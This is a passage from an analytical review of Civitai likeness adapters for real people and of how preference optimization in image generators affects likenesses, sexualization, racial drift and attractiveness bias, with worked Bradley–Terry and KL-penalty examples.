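Wagner and Cetinic tried to identify everyone whose likeness an adapter was made to reproduce. They extracted names from the adapters' titles and asked three language models who each person was. They kept an answer if all three models agreed on the person's sex and at least two agreed on the name and country. This left 8,243 people, most from the United States, Britain, Japan and other rich countries. Acting was the most common profession for both sexes. The second most common was adult performer for women and public figure for men.

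Wei and colleagues' counts don't support the statement in their summary of findings that the most common victims are social media celebrities, such as Instagram influencers. They list 3,916 models of actresses, compared with 296 of internet influencers and 145 of streamers. Some of the 1,663 listed under "model" are probably of people known mainly from Instagram, but even if all of them were, the online group would be much smaller than the actresses.

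Images of influencers and streamers were more often sexual than images of actors. Civitai had labelled 15.70% of the posted images made with models of streamers as NSFW, and 13.12% for influencers, compared with 9.73% for actresses and 3.44% for male actors.

Wei and colleagues found only 841 deepfake images of politicians, whereas two American politicians accounted for more than 113,000 of the images in DiffusionDB. The difference probably reflects what the two communities wanted, not who can be drawn without an adapter, since a base model can draw both famous politicians and film stars without one.

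### People who are barely public, or not public at all

The way these lists of occupations were made tends to exclude private persons. Wagner and Cetinic told their language models to answer "unknown" when unsure, so an adapter for somebody's coworker would normally be left off the list. Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT look for names and occupations in the descriptions of likeness models, and it found no name for about a quarter of the models. Some of those models may depict private persons, but nobody has checked.

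The tags offer some evidence about minor public figures. Among the "Celebrity" models, Hawkins and colleagues found 1,165 with an Instagram tag, 504 with a YouTube tag, 317 with a Twitch tag and 287 with a TikTok tag. Some of these people are widely known, but others are not, including the Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. In their *Monet* study, Wang and colleagues found 16 models of individual content creators with descriptions saying that the training pictures came from the creators' own social media accounts.

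Such accounts can supply all the pictures a maker needs to train a model. Many of the model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues read mentioned as few as 20 training pictures, fewer than many people have posted of themselves. Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that the threat had moved to "anyone with even a modest digital footprint".

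Soon after the bounties launched, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described one that offered payment for a model of a private person with no significant presence online. The article also quotes an influencer who was the subject of another bounty. She had dealt with misuse of her image for years and did not know what she could do about it.

These are single cases, and model-sharing sites are a bad place to look for more. Someone who makes an adapter for a film star may hope for downloads and followers, but someone who makes one for a classmate has no audience among strangers and good reasons to keep it private. On 4chan, where people could ask anonymously for finished pictures, more than half of the targets of sexual AI imagery were not celebrities.

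Surveys can reach private victims whom public uploads would not reveal. Hawkins and colleagues cite one survey in which 15% of US high school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. They also cite a survey by the British organisation Internet Matters in which 13% of UK teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake.

Neither percentage measures how many people were victims. A whole school can hear about one picture, so the number of cases could be much smaller than the 15% of students who know of one. "Experienced" is also vague. The title of Internet Matters' announcement refers to teenagers who had "encountered" nude deepfakes, which could include seeing one of a stranger. The surveys establish that sexual deepfakes have reached ordinary schools, but they don't show how many of the pictures came from shared adapters or what the makers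 would have requested from a mainstream image generator.

### Do rewards create the demand?

Civitai let users tip the makers of models they liked and vote on which models to feature in the site's online generator. It also had a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. Wagner and Cetinic argue that such features reinforce a loop in which makers produce what gets attention and the community comes to see it as normal. Their main evidence is that the NSFW share of images posted to Civitai rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

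A loop could produce that rise, but people who wanted sexual images may also have moved to Civitai as other services restricted them, or better models may have made such images easier to produce. Wagner and Cetinic describe the pattern as consistent with a self-reinforcing dynamic and don't test it against these alternatives. The rise is also in sexual images generally, and whatever caused it did not visibly increase the share of likeness models, which stayed at about 15% of the site between late 2023 and early 2025.

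Tips were too small to explain much about why people made likeness models, and makers would have earned more in tips from models of invented women. Hawkins and colleagues found that the "Celebrity" models had received about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents each. In the earlier data from Wei and colleagues, likeness models averaged less than one cent in tips, compared with about four and a half cents for other models. NSFW models averaged seven cents, almost twice as much as models without the label.

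Bounties can't account for much of the supply either. Users posted about 21 a month for real people, but in December 2024 they uploaded almost 2,400 new "Celebrity" models. Uploads had jumped in August 2024, the month Civitai banned bounties for real people. Flux also came out that month, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that its release drove the increase. The timing fits their explanation much better than one based on payment.

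Income from outside the site is harder to rule out. Wang and colleagues found in *Monet* that makers often link to pages where they sell models, pictures or custom training. One group of 668 connected models led to a price list and a record of 914 completed commissions. Those models were mainly for pornography and fictional characters. Nobody has measured what makers earn outside the site from likenesses of real people.

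Makers may also want status. Wei and colleagues mapped who followed whom among 214,218 Civitai users and found that people who shared likeness models tended to be more central than people who shared no abusive models. They had more followers, were followed by more influential users and more often linked separate communities. Among people who posted images rather than models, posting NSFW images was associated with being more central, but posting deepfakes alone was not.

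This is a correlation, and some of it may come from how Wei and colleagues defined their groups. They studied people who had shared at least three models, and counted someone as a deepfake creator if at least three of their models were deepfakes. A person with three models qualifies only if all of them are deepfakes, but a person with a hundred models needs only three. The definition therefore favours prolific makers, who would probably have more followers whatever they made. A better test would follow the same makers over time to see whether they made more models of real people after earlier ones had brought them attention.

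The effect of a reward is clearest in bounties. The buyer already has a person in mind before offering one. But 84.1% of all bounties in Ghosh and colleagues' data ended with an award, and most were for an adapter, which can circulate long after the sale. A few dollars from one buyer can therefore let many other people make pictures of someone they had never thought of asking for.

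## How does preference optimization change what a model draws?

Preference optimization makes a generator more likely to draw the kinds of pictures that people chose for a given prompt. It won't make the generator draw an actor for users who ask for a castle, because nobody compared pictures of actors with pictures of castles. The popularity of actors can still affect a model through the prompts and pictures that developers train on, rather than through the comparisons themselves.

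### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, apply it to text, but it works the same way for pictures. Each picture has a reward r, a number that depends on the picture and its prompt. The probability that someone chooses picture A over picture B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

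P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two pictures with equal rewards each win half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, the picture with the higher reward wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it wins 88%. The reward gap can also be calculated from the win rate. If a picture wins 80% of the time, its reward is ln(80 ÷ 20) = ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than its rival's.

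Nobody observes these rewards directly, so developers fit a reward model to recorded choices. For each pair, the formula converts the model's two scores into a probability for the choice the user made. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

Some developers have moved away from comparing pictures in pairs. For *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues had annotators score single pictures from 1 to 5, and trained one reward model on such scores and another on pairs. They found that the model trained on scores led to better pictures, though they support this with side-by-side examples rather than a measured rate. They attribute the difference to scores showing how good each picture is, while comparisons show only which one is better.

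### From scores to new probabilities

Training the generator solely to get the highest possible score tends to go wrong, because a reward model only approximates human judgement. When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2 on a preference score alone, the score kept rising while the quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. Engineers call this reward hacking.

A common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises

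average reward − β × distance from the base model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both models give every picture the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets how strongly moving away is penalized. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) gives the version for current image generators, which averages over the training prompts and applies the penalty at each denoising step.

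Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution. For each prompt, the best model satisfies

new probability of a picture = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. When comparing two kinds of picture, Z drops out, and the old odds are simply multiplied by exp(reward gap ÷ β). A small β therefore turns a mild preference into a large change. A picture with an old probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

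### An invented example

Suppose a prompt names a person, and the base model draws a recognisable face 30% of the time. If a site shows users random pairs of these images, 42% will contain one recognisable face and one unrecognisable one. If users pick the recognisable face in 80% of these mixed pairs, the reward gap is ln 4.

Before training, the odds of a recognisable face are 3 to 7, or 30%. At β = 1, training multiplies those odds by 4, giving 12 to 7, or about 63%. At β = 0.5, it multiplies them by 16, giving 48 to 7, or about 87%.

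Now suppose that 2% of the base model's pictures are sexualized for a prompt that didn't ask for this, and that users pick the sexualized picture in 60% of mixed pairs. The gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At β = 0.5 the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the share reaches about 4.4%, which is still small but more than double the original.

| Kind of picture | Share before | Chosen in mixed pairs | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
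|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable face | 30% | 80% | 63% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Unrequested sexualized image | 2% | 60% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 54% |
| The same, if users tend to reject it | 2% | 40% | 1.3% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

The example assumes that pictures differ in only one respect, that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Its values of β can't be compared directly with those in real systems. Ban and colleagues used a penalty weight of only 0.0001 for FLUX.2, but their rewards were on a different scale, and they stopped after 150 rounds of training.

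### Ways to train or select

Reinforcement learning is now the most prominent way to pursue this goal. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, analyse Flow-GRPO, a widely used method. For each prompt, the generator draws a group of pictures (24 in the released version), and a reward model or other judge scores them. Flow-GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. It then changes the generator's weights to make the denoising steps behind above-average pictures more likely and those behind below-average pictures less likely.

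The model can learn only from differences that appear within a group. In the example above, 62% of groups of 24 would contain no sexualized picture, so those groups would have no direct effect on how often the model draws one.

Because a reward model is itself a neural network, software can calculate how a small change to a picture would change its score. Direct-gradient methods, such as DRaFT and ReFL, trace this back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. The calculation takes a lot of memory and computing power. This kind of training is also easy to overdo. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) notes that pushing a reward too far often leads to unrecognisable content and less varied pictures.

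Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of the two models:

reward = β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) + β × ln Z

Z is the same for every picture made from one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Developers can therefore train the generator directly on the pairs, adjusting it until the rewards implied by its own probabilities predict which picture users chose.

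Calculating the probability that a diffusion model will produce a particular picture is impractical, so Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, 2024). The method adds random noise to the winning and losing pictures, and both the generator being trained and a frozen copy of the original predict that noise. Training lowers the generator's error on the winner and raises it on the loser, both relative to the frozen copy's errors. This makes pictures like the winner more likely for that prompt. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, notes that the method only approximates the exact loss, by minimising an upper bound on it.

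DPO can work entirely from stored pairs, while reinforcement learning needs new pictures from the current model at every update. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this takes a lot of computation and makes training less stable. But the new pictures show how the model behaves now, whereas stored pairs may come from much older generators.

Developers can also select among a model's outputs without changing its weights. In best-of-n selection, the model draws n pictures and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Kirstain and colleagues tried this with PickScore, varying both the starting noise and the wording around the prompt. Human raters preferred the selected picture to the plain model's picture 71.4% of the time.

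This kind of selection keeps the highest-scoring picture, however small its lead. If a reward model scores recognisable faces slightly higher, and nothing else differs, best-of-8 selection raises their share from 30% to 94%. With the same slight advantage in score, the share of unrequested sexualized pictures rises from 2% to 15%, compared with 4.4% for the penalized optimum at β = 0.5. In real use, other differences between the pictures would usually outweigh a small gap in score.

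Another option is to optimize the starting noise so that it leads to a high-scoring picture, again without changing the generator. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes two such methods, DOODL and ReNO. ReNO is much faster because it works with generators that draw a picture in a single step.

Training often achieves little more than picking the best of several pictures from the untrained model would. Zhang and Liu compared the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO training on 553 prompts that training had not used, with 32 pictures per prompt. The prompts tested six skills, such as counting objects and placing one object beside another, and an object detector judged the results. Training raised the share of correct pictures from 51% to 91%. On five of the six skills, picking the best of eight pictures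 from the untrained model achieved 90% of the gain.

Spatial relations, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella, were the exception. The base model got these right 16% of the time and the trained model 94%. The trained model succeeded 93% of the time on the 31 such prompts that the base model had failed in all 32 attempts. Zhang and Liu suggest that these failures had a common cause, so that successes on some prompts also fixed others.

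Learning to place a cup to the left of an umbrella can help a model place a dog to the left of a bench, but learning which face goes with one actor's name does little to help it draw anyone else. Preference optimization therefore probably could not teach a generator the face of a private person whom the base model has never learned to draw. This is an inference, since Zhang and Liu tested objects, not people.

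### What current image models report using

DPO came into use first. Karthik and colleagues report that developers had tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with it on 3 million human preferences. By August 2025, *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) described using DPO for relatively large-scale training, then a small amount of GRPO for fine adjustments. *Z-Image* (2025) reports using the two methods in the same order. Flow-GRPO adapts GRPO to image generators.

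In 2026 the emphasis shifted towards reinforcement learning with several rewards at once. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate rewards for beauty, match to the prompt and portraits. Xu and colleagues then trained one version of that model to generate pictures and another to edit them, and combined the two by training a single model to imitate both. *Lens* (2026) uses rubrics (explicit lists of criteria) as reinforcement learning rewards.

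These rewards don't always come from users' votes. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes a reward model trained without human annotation. Its developers used a rule of thumb to form pairs from the generator's own output and real pictures collected for an earlier stage of training. Ban and colleagues had millions of votes, but an automated judge preferred their preference-only version of FLUX.2 to the base model just 50.7% of the time. This rose to 66.0% when they added checks on the content of the pictures and some further steps.

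### Where popularity enters

Suppose people like pictures of film stars so much that every picture made from a prompt naming one should get 5 extra points of reward. Both pictures in a pair come from the same prompt, so both would get the 5 points. The difference between their rewards would stay the same, and so would the predicted choice. A reward model fitted to these choices could not learn the bonus.

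Adding the bonus by hand would make no difference either, because it would multiply the weight of every picture for that prompt by the same factor, and dividing by Z would remove that factor. Rafailov and colleagues prove both results for any term in the reward that depends only on the prompt. Flow-GRPO removes the term by subtracting the group's average. In best-of-n selection, every candidate gets the same bonus, so their ranking doesn't change.

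Absolute ratings, such as the 1-to-5 scores that Xu and colleagues collected, can record that people like one subject more than another. But their training also compares each picture with others from the same prompt, so any bonus for the subject cancels out. That bonus would matter if a developer ranked pictures from *different* prompts, for example to choose a training set. Kirstain and colleagues suggest using PickScore to build better datasets, but its training compared only pictures that shared a prompt, so the votes don't determine how the score of a picture of an actor should compare with that of a castle.

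The prompt distribution affects which prompts get the most training, and the choices between images affect how the model's output changes. In the exact solution, each prompt has its own optimum regardless of how often it occurs. But real training is limited and all prompts share one set of weights, so a model trained on thousands of prompts for portraits of actors will probably improve more at those than at something it is trained on only twice.

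In one run, Zhang and Liu trained a model only on spatial relations, left out 20 kinds of object, and then tested it on prompts that the base model had never solved. After 78,000 training pictures, the model solved them 45% of the time if both objects had appeared in training, but 14% of the time if neither had. Whether the exact prompt had appeared made no measurable difference. By analogy, training on some actors might slightly improve the likenesses of others, but nobody in these studies tested that.

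Developers adjust the mix of prompts. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes changing it during training. Xu and colleagues had the base model draw several pictures for each candidate prompt and kept the prompt only if the best and worst scores were far enough apart. A prompt naming a film star could pass this test if the model draws the star well only some of the time and the reward model's scores reflect the likeness. A prompt naming a private person would produce pictures of strangers, none more accurate than the others, but it might still pass because the pictures differ in quality.

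Training directly on popular images is different because the model learns to imitate the collection, including how often things appear in it, rather than comparing winning and losing pictures made from the same prompt. If a developer took the 10,000 most-liked portraits from a website, captioned them all "a beautiful woman", and 3,000 of them showed one actress, a model that learned the collection perfectly would draw her for about 30% of requests for "a beautiful woman". Accurate captions with her name would greatly reduce this effect, since the model could then link her face to her name.

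An early method falls between the two. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures from DiffusionDB that they chose using their reward model, the Human Preference Score. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring picture if it stood out enough from the others. They also included low-scoring pictures, with the words "Weird image." added to the prompt, so that the model could later avoid whatever it associated with those words. They compared pictures only within each prompt, so an actor's popularity could not raise a picture's score, but a subject that appeared in more prompts could supply more of the training pictures.

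Current developers describe selecting images more carefully. For the supervised stage before preference training, Qwen-Image's developers looked for pictures that were clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic. This selection doesn't depend on likes, but it still reflects preferences about how pictures should look.

### Prompts that outlive their dataset

Prompts can be reused after the pictures and votes collected with them are out of date. Karthik and colleagues built their dataset by having newer generators draw pictures for the roughly 58,000 prompts in Pick-a-Pic's second version. Five existing models, including PickScore and ImageReward, then scored the pictures in place of human voters. Karthik and colleagues put the cost at about $200, compared with nearly $50,000 for the original dataset.

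The method replaces all the images and direct human choices but keeps the prompts. If someone used the Pick-a-Pic app in 2023 to request a picture of an actress, a newer generator could draw her again, and a reward model could select the best version. Karthik and colleagues used the results to tune SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Methods like this can therefore train models on the original mix of requests, even if the developers never look at the original images.

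The old choices also still influence training through PickScore. In 2026, Ban and colleagues tried PickScore in place of their own reward model, and their full method still beat the base model 62.6% of the time. They plan to release 1,000 of their prompts so that others can repeat the training with PickScore.

### Three possible effects

**Better likenesses of named people** are an inferred effect of ordinary preference training. The worked example shows how training could improve likenesses, and rewards for matching the prompt should improve them further if the judge can recognise the person. But the closest evidence from a real system points the other way. In one of Xu and colleagues' setups, rewards rose steadily while the model lost the ability to reproduce well-known celebrities.

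Xu and colleagues traced the loss of celebrity faces to a setup that left out classifier-free guidance, a technique that exaggerates the difference between what a model would draw with the prompt and without it. The base model relied on guidance to reproduce what it had learned. They treated the loss as a defect and fixed it by using guidance when drawing the training pictures. Their account shows that a rising preference score does not guarantee better likenesses, but they don't report whether the final model drew celebrities better than the base model did.

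Some developers also optimize directly for likeness by using it as the reward. *ID-Aligner* (2024) describes a system that takes a reference photograph of a person and draws new pictures of them. Software crops the face from the photograph and from the new picture, a face-recognition model turns each into a list of numbers, and the reward is the similarity between the lists. Xu and colleagues use a face-identity reward for editing, and their examples show faces better preserved after training. Such rewards work for any face in a photograph, including a private person's.

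Preference optimization is known to idealize faces, and this is partly intended. Annotators for Xu and colleagues' portrait reward rated facial attractiveness, along with the realism of skin and hair. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, found that preference-aligned generation makes faces younger and more feminine. Whether preference optimization makes bodies more or less sexualized depends on what people choose and what each reward model learns from those choices, so the direction can't be predicted from the formula alone. Either change may carry over to pictures of named people, but this is an inference. If it does, a user could ask for an ordinary picture of a politician and get a younger or more sexualized version of her.

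It is partly established that preference training makes **unnamed faces drift towards a few familiar types**. Several studies have found that it can make a model's pictures more alike. In Zhang and Liu's tests, a measure of the variety among pictures from the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. Some of that fall comes from the model making fewer failed pictures, which vary more than correct ones. The loss also isn't inevitable. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports that its method, which learns to choose better starting noise, preserved nearly all of the original variety.

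The claim that the remaining faces would resemble particular celebrities is only an inference. A general preference for attractive faces could produce a narrow type that looks like nobody in particular. In their user study, Mannering and colleagues found that participants did not rank familiar-looking faces significantly higher. When a prompt names no one but the image shows a recognisable person, popular training images with vague captions seem a more likely cause than preference votes.

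### What would counteract these effects

A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model limits all three effects. In an example from Zhang and Liu, the base model drew "a purple bear" as a toy, which their object detector didn't count as a bear. Training with the penalty didn't change this. Training without it produced a proper bear, but the pictures all took on the same pale background and nearly identical compositions. However, the penalty also holds back improvements and preserves the base model's existing biases.

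Training can make unrequested sexualized pictures rarer if annotators tend to reject them. If these pictures win only 40% of mixed pairs, their share falls from 2% to 0.9% at β = 0.5 instead of rising to 4.4%. Developers could encourage such choices by telling annotators to consider harm, as ImageReward's developers did. But annotators must see some of these pictures to reject them, and with a starting share of 2%, only about 4% of random pairs would be mixed.

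An automatic veto doesn't depend on votes. Ban and colleagues found that their tuned model tended to add garbled text and to turn cartoons into photographs. They built detectors for both faults and cancelled any positive preference reward for a picture in which either was detected. They found that this worked much better than giving extra reward for avoiding the faults. Developers could build a similar detector for unrequested nudity. This would remove the incentive to produce such pictures, but it would not push their reward below the average, so developers would need other measures to make them rarer than in the base model.

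Requested likenesses are harder to handle through preference optimization than unrequested ones, because the user wants a result the developer may want to prevent. A reward for following the prompt favors the likeness, so a safety reward has to counteract it. Removing prompts that name real people from the tuning data would avoid training on this conflict, but the model could still draw faces it learned before tuning.

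A separate filter can block a request before the generator draws anything, or check the picture before the user sees it. Preference training only changes which pictures the generator is likely to draw for a given prompt, so the filter can refuse a sexual request about a real person however highly the reward model would score the result. Blocking the request before generation also keeps it from producing new preference pairs. The filter works on a service that the developer runs, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the generator without it, or add a LoRA adapter for a face that the base model never learned.

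## What has been measured when image models are optimized for preference?

Researchers have found that optimizing pictures for human preference can sexualize women and make faces more attractive, younger and whiter. These tests did not involve named people, and no published study appears to have tested whether preference optimization makes a generator better at drawing a particular actor or politician.

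### Sexualized pictures from ordinary prompts

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on sexualization. The study used ReNO to optimize the starting noise over 100 rounds per picture on three single-step generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

The prompts asked for a "full body photo" of a male or female person, often specifying one of six racial or ethnic groups and one of 35 situations, such as riding a bike, holding a book or eating a pizza. None asked for anything sexual.

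They compared each picture before and after optimization in two ways. A classifier made by the image company Freepik sorted the pictures into neutral, low, medium and high, and they counted everything except neutral as NSFW. Separate software divided the visible person into regions, from which they calculated

skin exposure = bare body skin ÷ (bare body skin + face + clothing + hair)

PickScore had the largest effect on both measures. Optimizing for it raised the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones. Of all the pairings of reward model and generator, PickScore with PixArt-α raised the NSFW rate the most, by 25 points.

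Other rewards had a similar gender gap on SD-Turbo. One was ImageReward, although its annotators had rated pictures for harmlessness. Another was the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which scores how a picture looks regardless of the prompt.

### Could something else explain the increase?

Errors in the NSFW classifier could exaggerate the gap between women and men. If its error rates are the same before and after optimization, then

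measured rise = true rise × (recall − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the fraction of non-NSFW pictures that the classifier flags. Suppose the true rise is 10 points and the false alarm rate is 5% for both sexes, but the classifier catches 90% of NSFW pictures of women and only 50% of those of men. The measured rise would be 8.5 points for women and 4.5 for men, a difference due entirely to the classifier.

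For classifier errors to explain the whole gap, the term in brackets would have to be about 2.7 times as large for women as for men. That would be a very lopsided classifier, and the skin measure, which doesn't depend on it, showed a gap of similar size, so classifier errors probably explain only part of the difference. The NSFW count includes pictures in the "low" category, so it is less clear how bad the extra ones were. Bare skin isn't always sexual either, as Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge, and some of their prompts put people on a beach or next to a surfboard.

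The base model's training data must also contribute to these images. ReNO changes only the noise, so a generator that produces a half-dressed woman for a prompt about a bicycle could already make that image, and the reward model only made it more likely.

Generators can sexualize people without any preference tuning. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 60 young social media users rated 1,200 pictures from two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. The prompts described people's appearance, such as their hair, nose or style. About 22% of the ratings fell in the more sexual half of a six-point scale, 74% put the person between 18 and 34, and 86.5% chose one of the three lightest of six skin types. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had no preference alignment, according to Mannering and colleagues, who checked developers' technical reports.

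Dinkar and colleagues emphasize that F-Lite produced sexual pictures even though its developers had trained it only on images labelled safe for work. The 22% figure combines both generators, but the researchers found no significant difference between them. Pictures generated from prompts describing features often considered ugly, such as frizzy hair, tended to get more sexual ratings. The results show how much sexualization can exist without preference tuning, but the study didn't compare a generator before and after tuning, so it can't show whether tuning adds more.

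The before-and-after comparison in *Bias at the End of the Score* addresses this because it kept the generator and prompt the same. Any change to the noise might have had some effect, so Abdel Magid and colleagues included a control reward based on fine detail in the image, which involved no training data. PickScore raised both measures more than any other reward they tried, so something it learned probably contributed to the increase.

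That something may have come from Pick-a-Pic, where the Concept2Concept audit found sexual pictures among users' choices. A simple test would be to have PickScore score pairs of pictures that differ only in how much the person is wearing. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched pictures, but those differed in race and gender, not clothing.

A larger gap in the evidence is that this test optimized one picture at a time and did not tune any generator's weights. None of the studies discussed here measured sexualization before and after tuning a generator on preferences. Companies also often combine several rewards, whereas this test optimized heavily for one. The 19-point rise is good evidence of what PickScore favours when optimized without constraints, but it doesn't show how large a rise to expect in a commercial image generator.

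### Drift toward White faces

In another experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether optimization changes a person's apparent race when the prompt doesn't mention it. The generators rarely drew, say, a Black woman for "a photo of a doctor", so the researchers first searched for starting noise that produced such a picture. They then optimized that noise for each reward.

The researchers judged apparent race using CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers. They compared each generated picture with portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race. After optimization for the Human Preference Score (HPS), 89.2% of the pictures that had shown non-White people appeared to show White people. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% when CLIP supplied the reward. Pictures that had shown White people nearly always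 still appeared to show White people.

One possible explanation is that the researchers had to search for unusual noise, and almost any change to it would bring back the generator's usual White doctor. But the direction of the change mattered, because when they ran the optimization in reverse to lower the score, it also changed the noise but better preserved the race of non-White subjects.

Optimizing for CLIP directly produced the smallest shift of the three. This is evidence against another concern, that optimizing for HPS, which was built from CLIP, may have exploited quirks in CLIP that change how it classifies race without visibly changing the face. Optimizing for CLIP directly should have exploited those quirks most.

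Tests on matched images gave similar results. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in apparent race and gender, using the same prompts, and compared the rankings. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". PickScore showed smaller differences. For occupations, reward models tended to score men higher in jobs held mostly by men in the United States, and women higher in jobs held mostly by women. The matches were imperfect because some images also differed in details such as earrings, facial hair or background.

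A name in the prompt might protect against this drift because it specifies whose face to draw. If the generator has learned that face only roughly, the name may help little, and optimization could make the likeness worse. Nobody has tested either possibility.

### Why attractive faces win

Mannering and colleagues studied the source of such preferences in human raters. They recruited 51 participants online and kept 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. Half the faces were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and half came from a generator trained on such portraits, but participants were told beforehand that all of them were AI-generated. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated each face for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity on a scale from 0 to 100.

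The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so neither face should look more artificial than the other. Participants still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, both when told to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when told to judge aesthetics (p = 0.0006). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, so chance is a poor explanation for either result.

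The effect was larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). This evidence is weaker, but it is useful to dataset makers because they can easily change their instructions. A weakness of the whole study is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so ranking a face first may have led them to rate it as more attractive.

### Do people prefer faces they recognise?

The photographs were of celebrities, and participants were not significantly more likely to rank familiar faces higher. If people voted for faces just because they recognised them, reward models could learn to favour famous faces even when the prompt named no one.

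The result does not show that familiarity has no effect. Mannering and colleagues give no p-value, effect size or confidence interval for it, so readers can't tell how large an effect the data would rule out. By a rough calculation, if the 47 people were split evenly between the instructions, a test on one group would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of half a standard deviation, but only about a 25% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. Optimization can turn a small preference into a large change in output, so an effect that this study would usually miss could still matter.

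The study is some evidence against a strong general preference for familiar faces. The same participants clearly preferred attractive faces, and an equally consistent effect of familiarity would probably have shown up too.

A participant may also have found a face familiar because it looked typical or resembled a friend, rather than because it belonged to someone famous. Nobody in the study had asked for a particular person. A user who types an actor's name presumably wants the picture to look like that actor, and a ranking of unnamed faces can't show how much that resemblance matters to the user.

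### From votes to leaderboards and reward models

Leaderboards such as Arena's turn votes between pictures into ratings. Mannering and colleagues simulated this with the Elo system. They compared real photographs of less attractive people, whose average attractiveness rating was 34, with generated pictures of more attractive people, whose average was 68. Over 10,000 simulated tournaments, the generated pictures finished about 124 Elo points ahead. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means winning about 67% of comparisons.

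When they instead chose more attractive real faces and less attractive generated ones, the real photographs led by only about 12 points. But the attractiveness gap was 10 points on the rating scale, compared with 34 in the other simulation, so the two simulations aren't symmetric. Mannering and colleagues describe both as constructed scenarios that reveal a vulnerability and don't measure how distorted real leaderboards are. Still, a developer could gain votes by making faces more attractive without making the pictures any better, which could also reward a worse likeness of an ordinary-looking person.

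Reward models have the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues tested this by editing 100 portraits with software that changes one of 40 features at a time, such as pale skin or bushy eyebrows, and correlating the strength of each edit with the reward model's score.

| Reward model | Correlation of score with attractiveness | Rank among the 40 features |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
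| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlations for CLIP or the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, neither of which was trained on human choices between pictures. Since several of the preference models started as CLIP, this suggests their correlation with attractiveness came from preference data. ImageReward's lower figure may reflect its annotators' instructions, which put the least emphasis on personal taste.

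Editing a face to be more attractive can change other things too, such as the sharpness of the picture. Mannering and colleagues therefore also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, whose training data included real images. The scores still correlated with attractiveness, but less strongly, at 0.35.

### What optimization does to faces

Optimization can override an explicit request. Mannering and colleagues gave PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to raise the score from the reward model HPSv2.1. The average attractiveness of the faces, estimated by a separate model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. With SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account, so its score should have fallen as the faces stopped matching the request, but it rose.

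A reward that can outweigh the word "unattractive" in a prompt might also outweigh the crooked nose or heavy jaw that makes someone recognisable, which is a reason to doubt that preference optimization generally improves likenesses.

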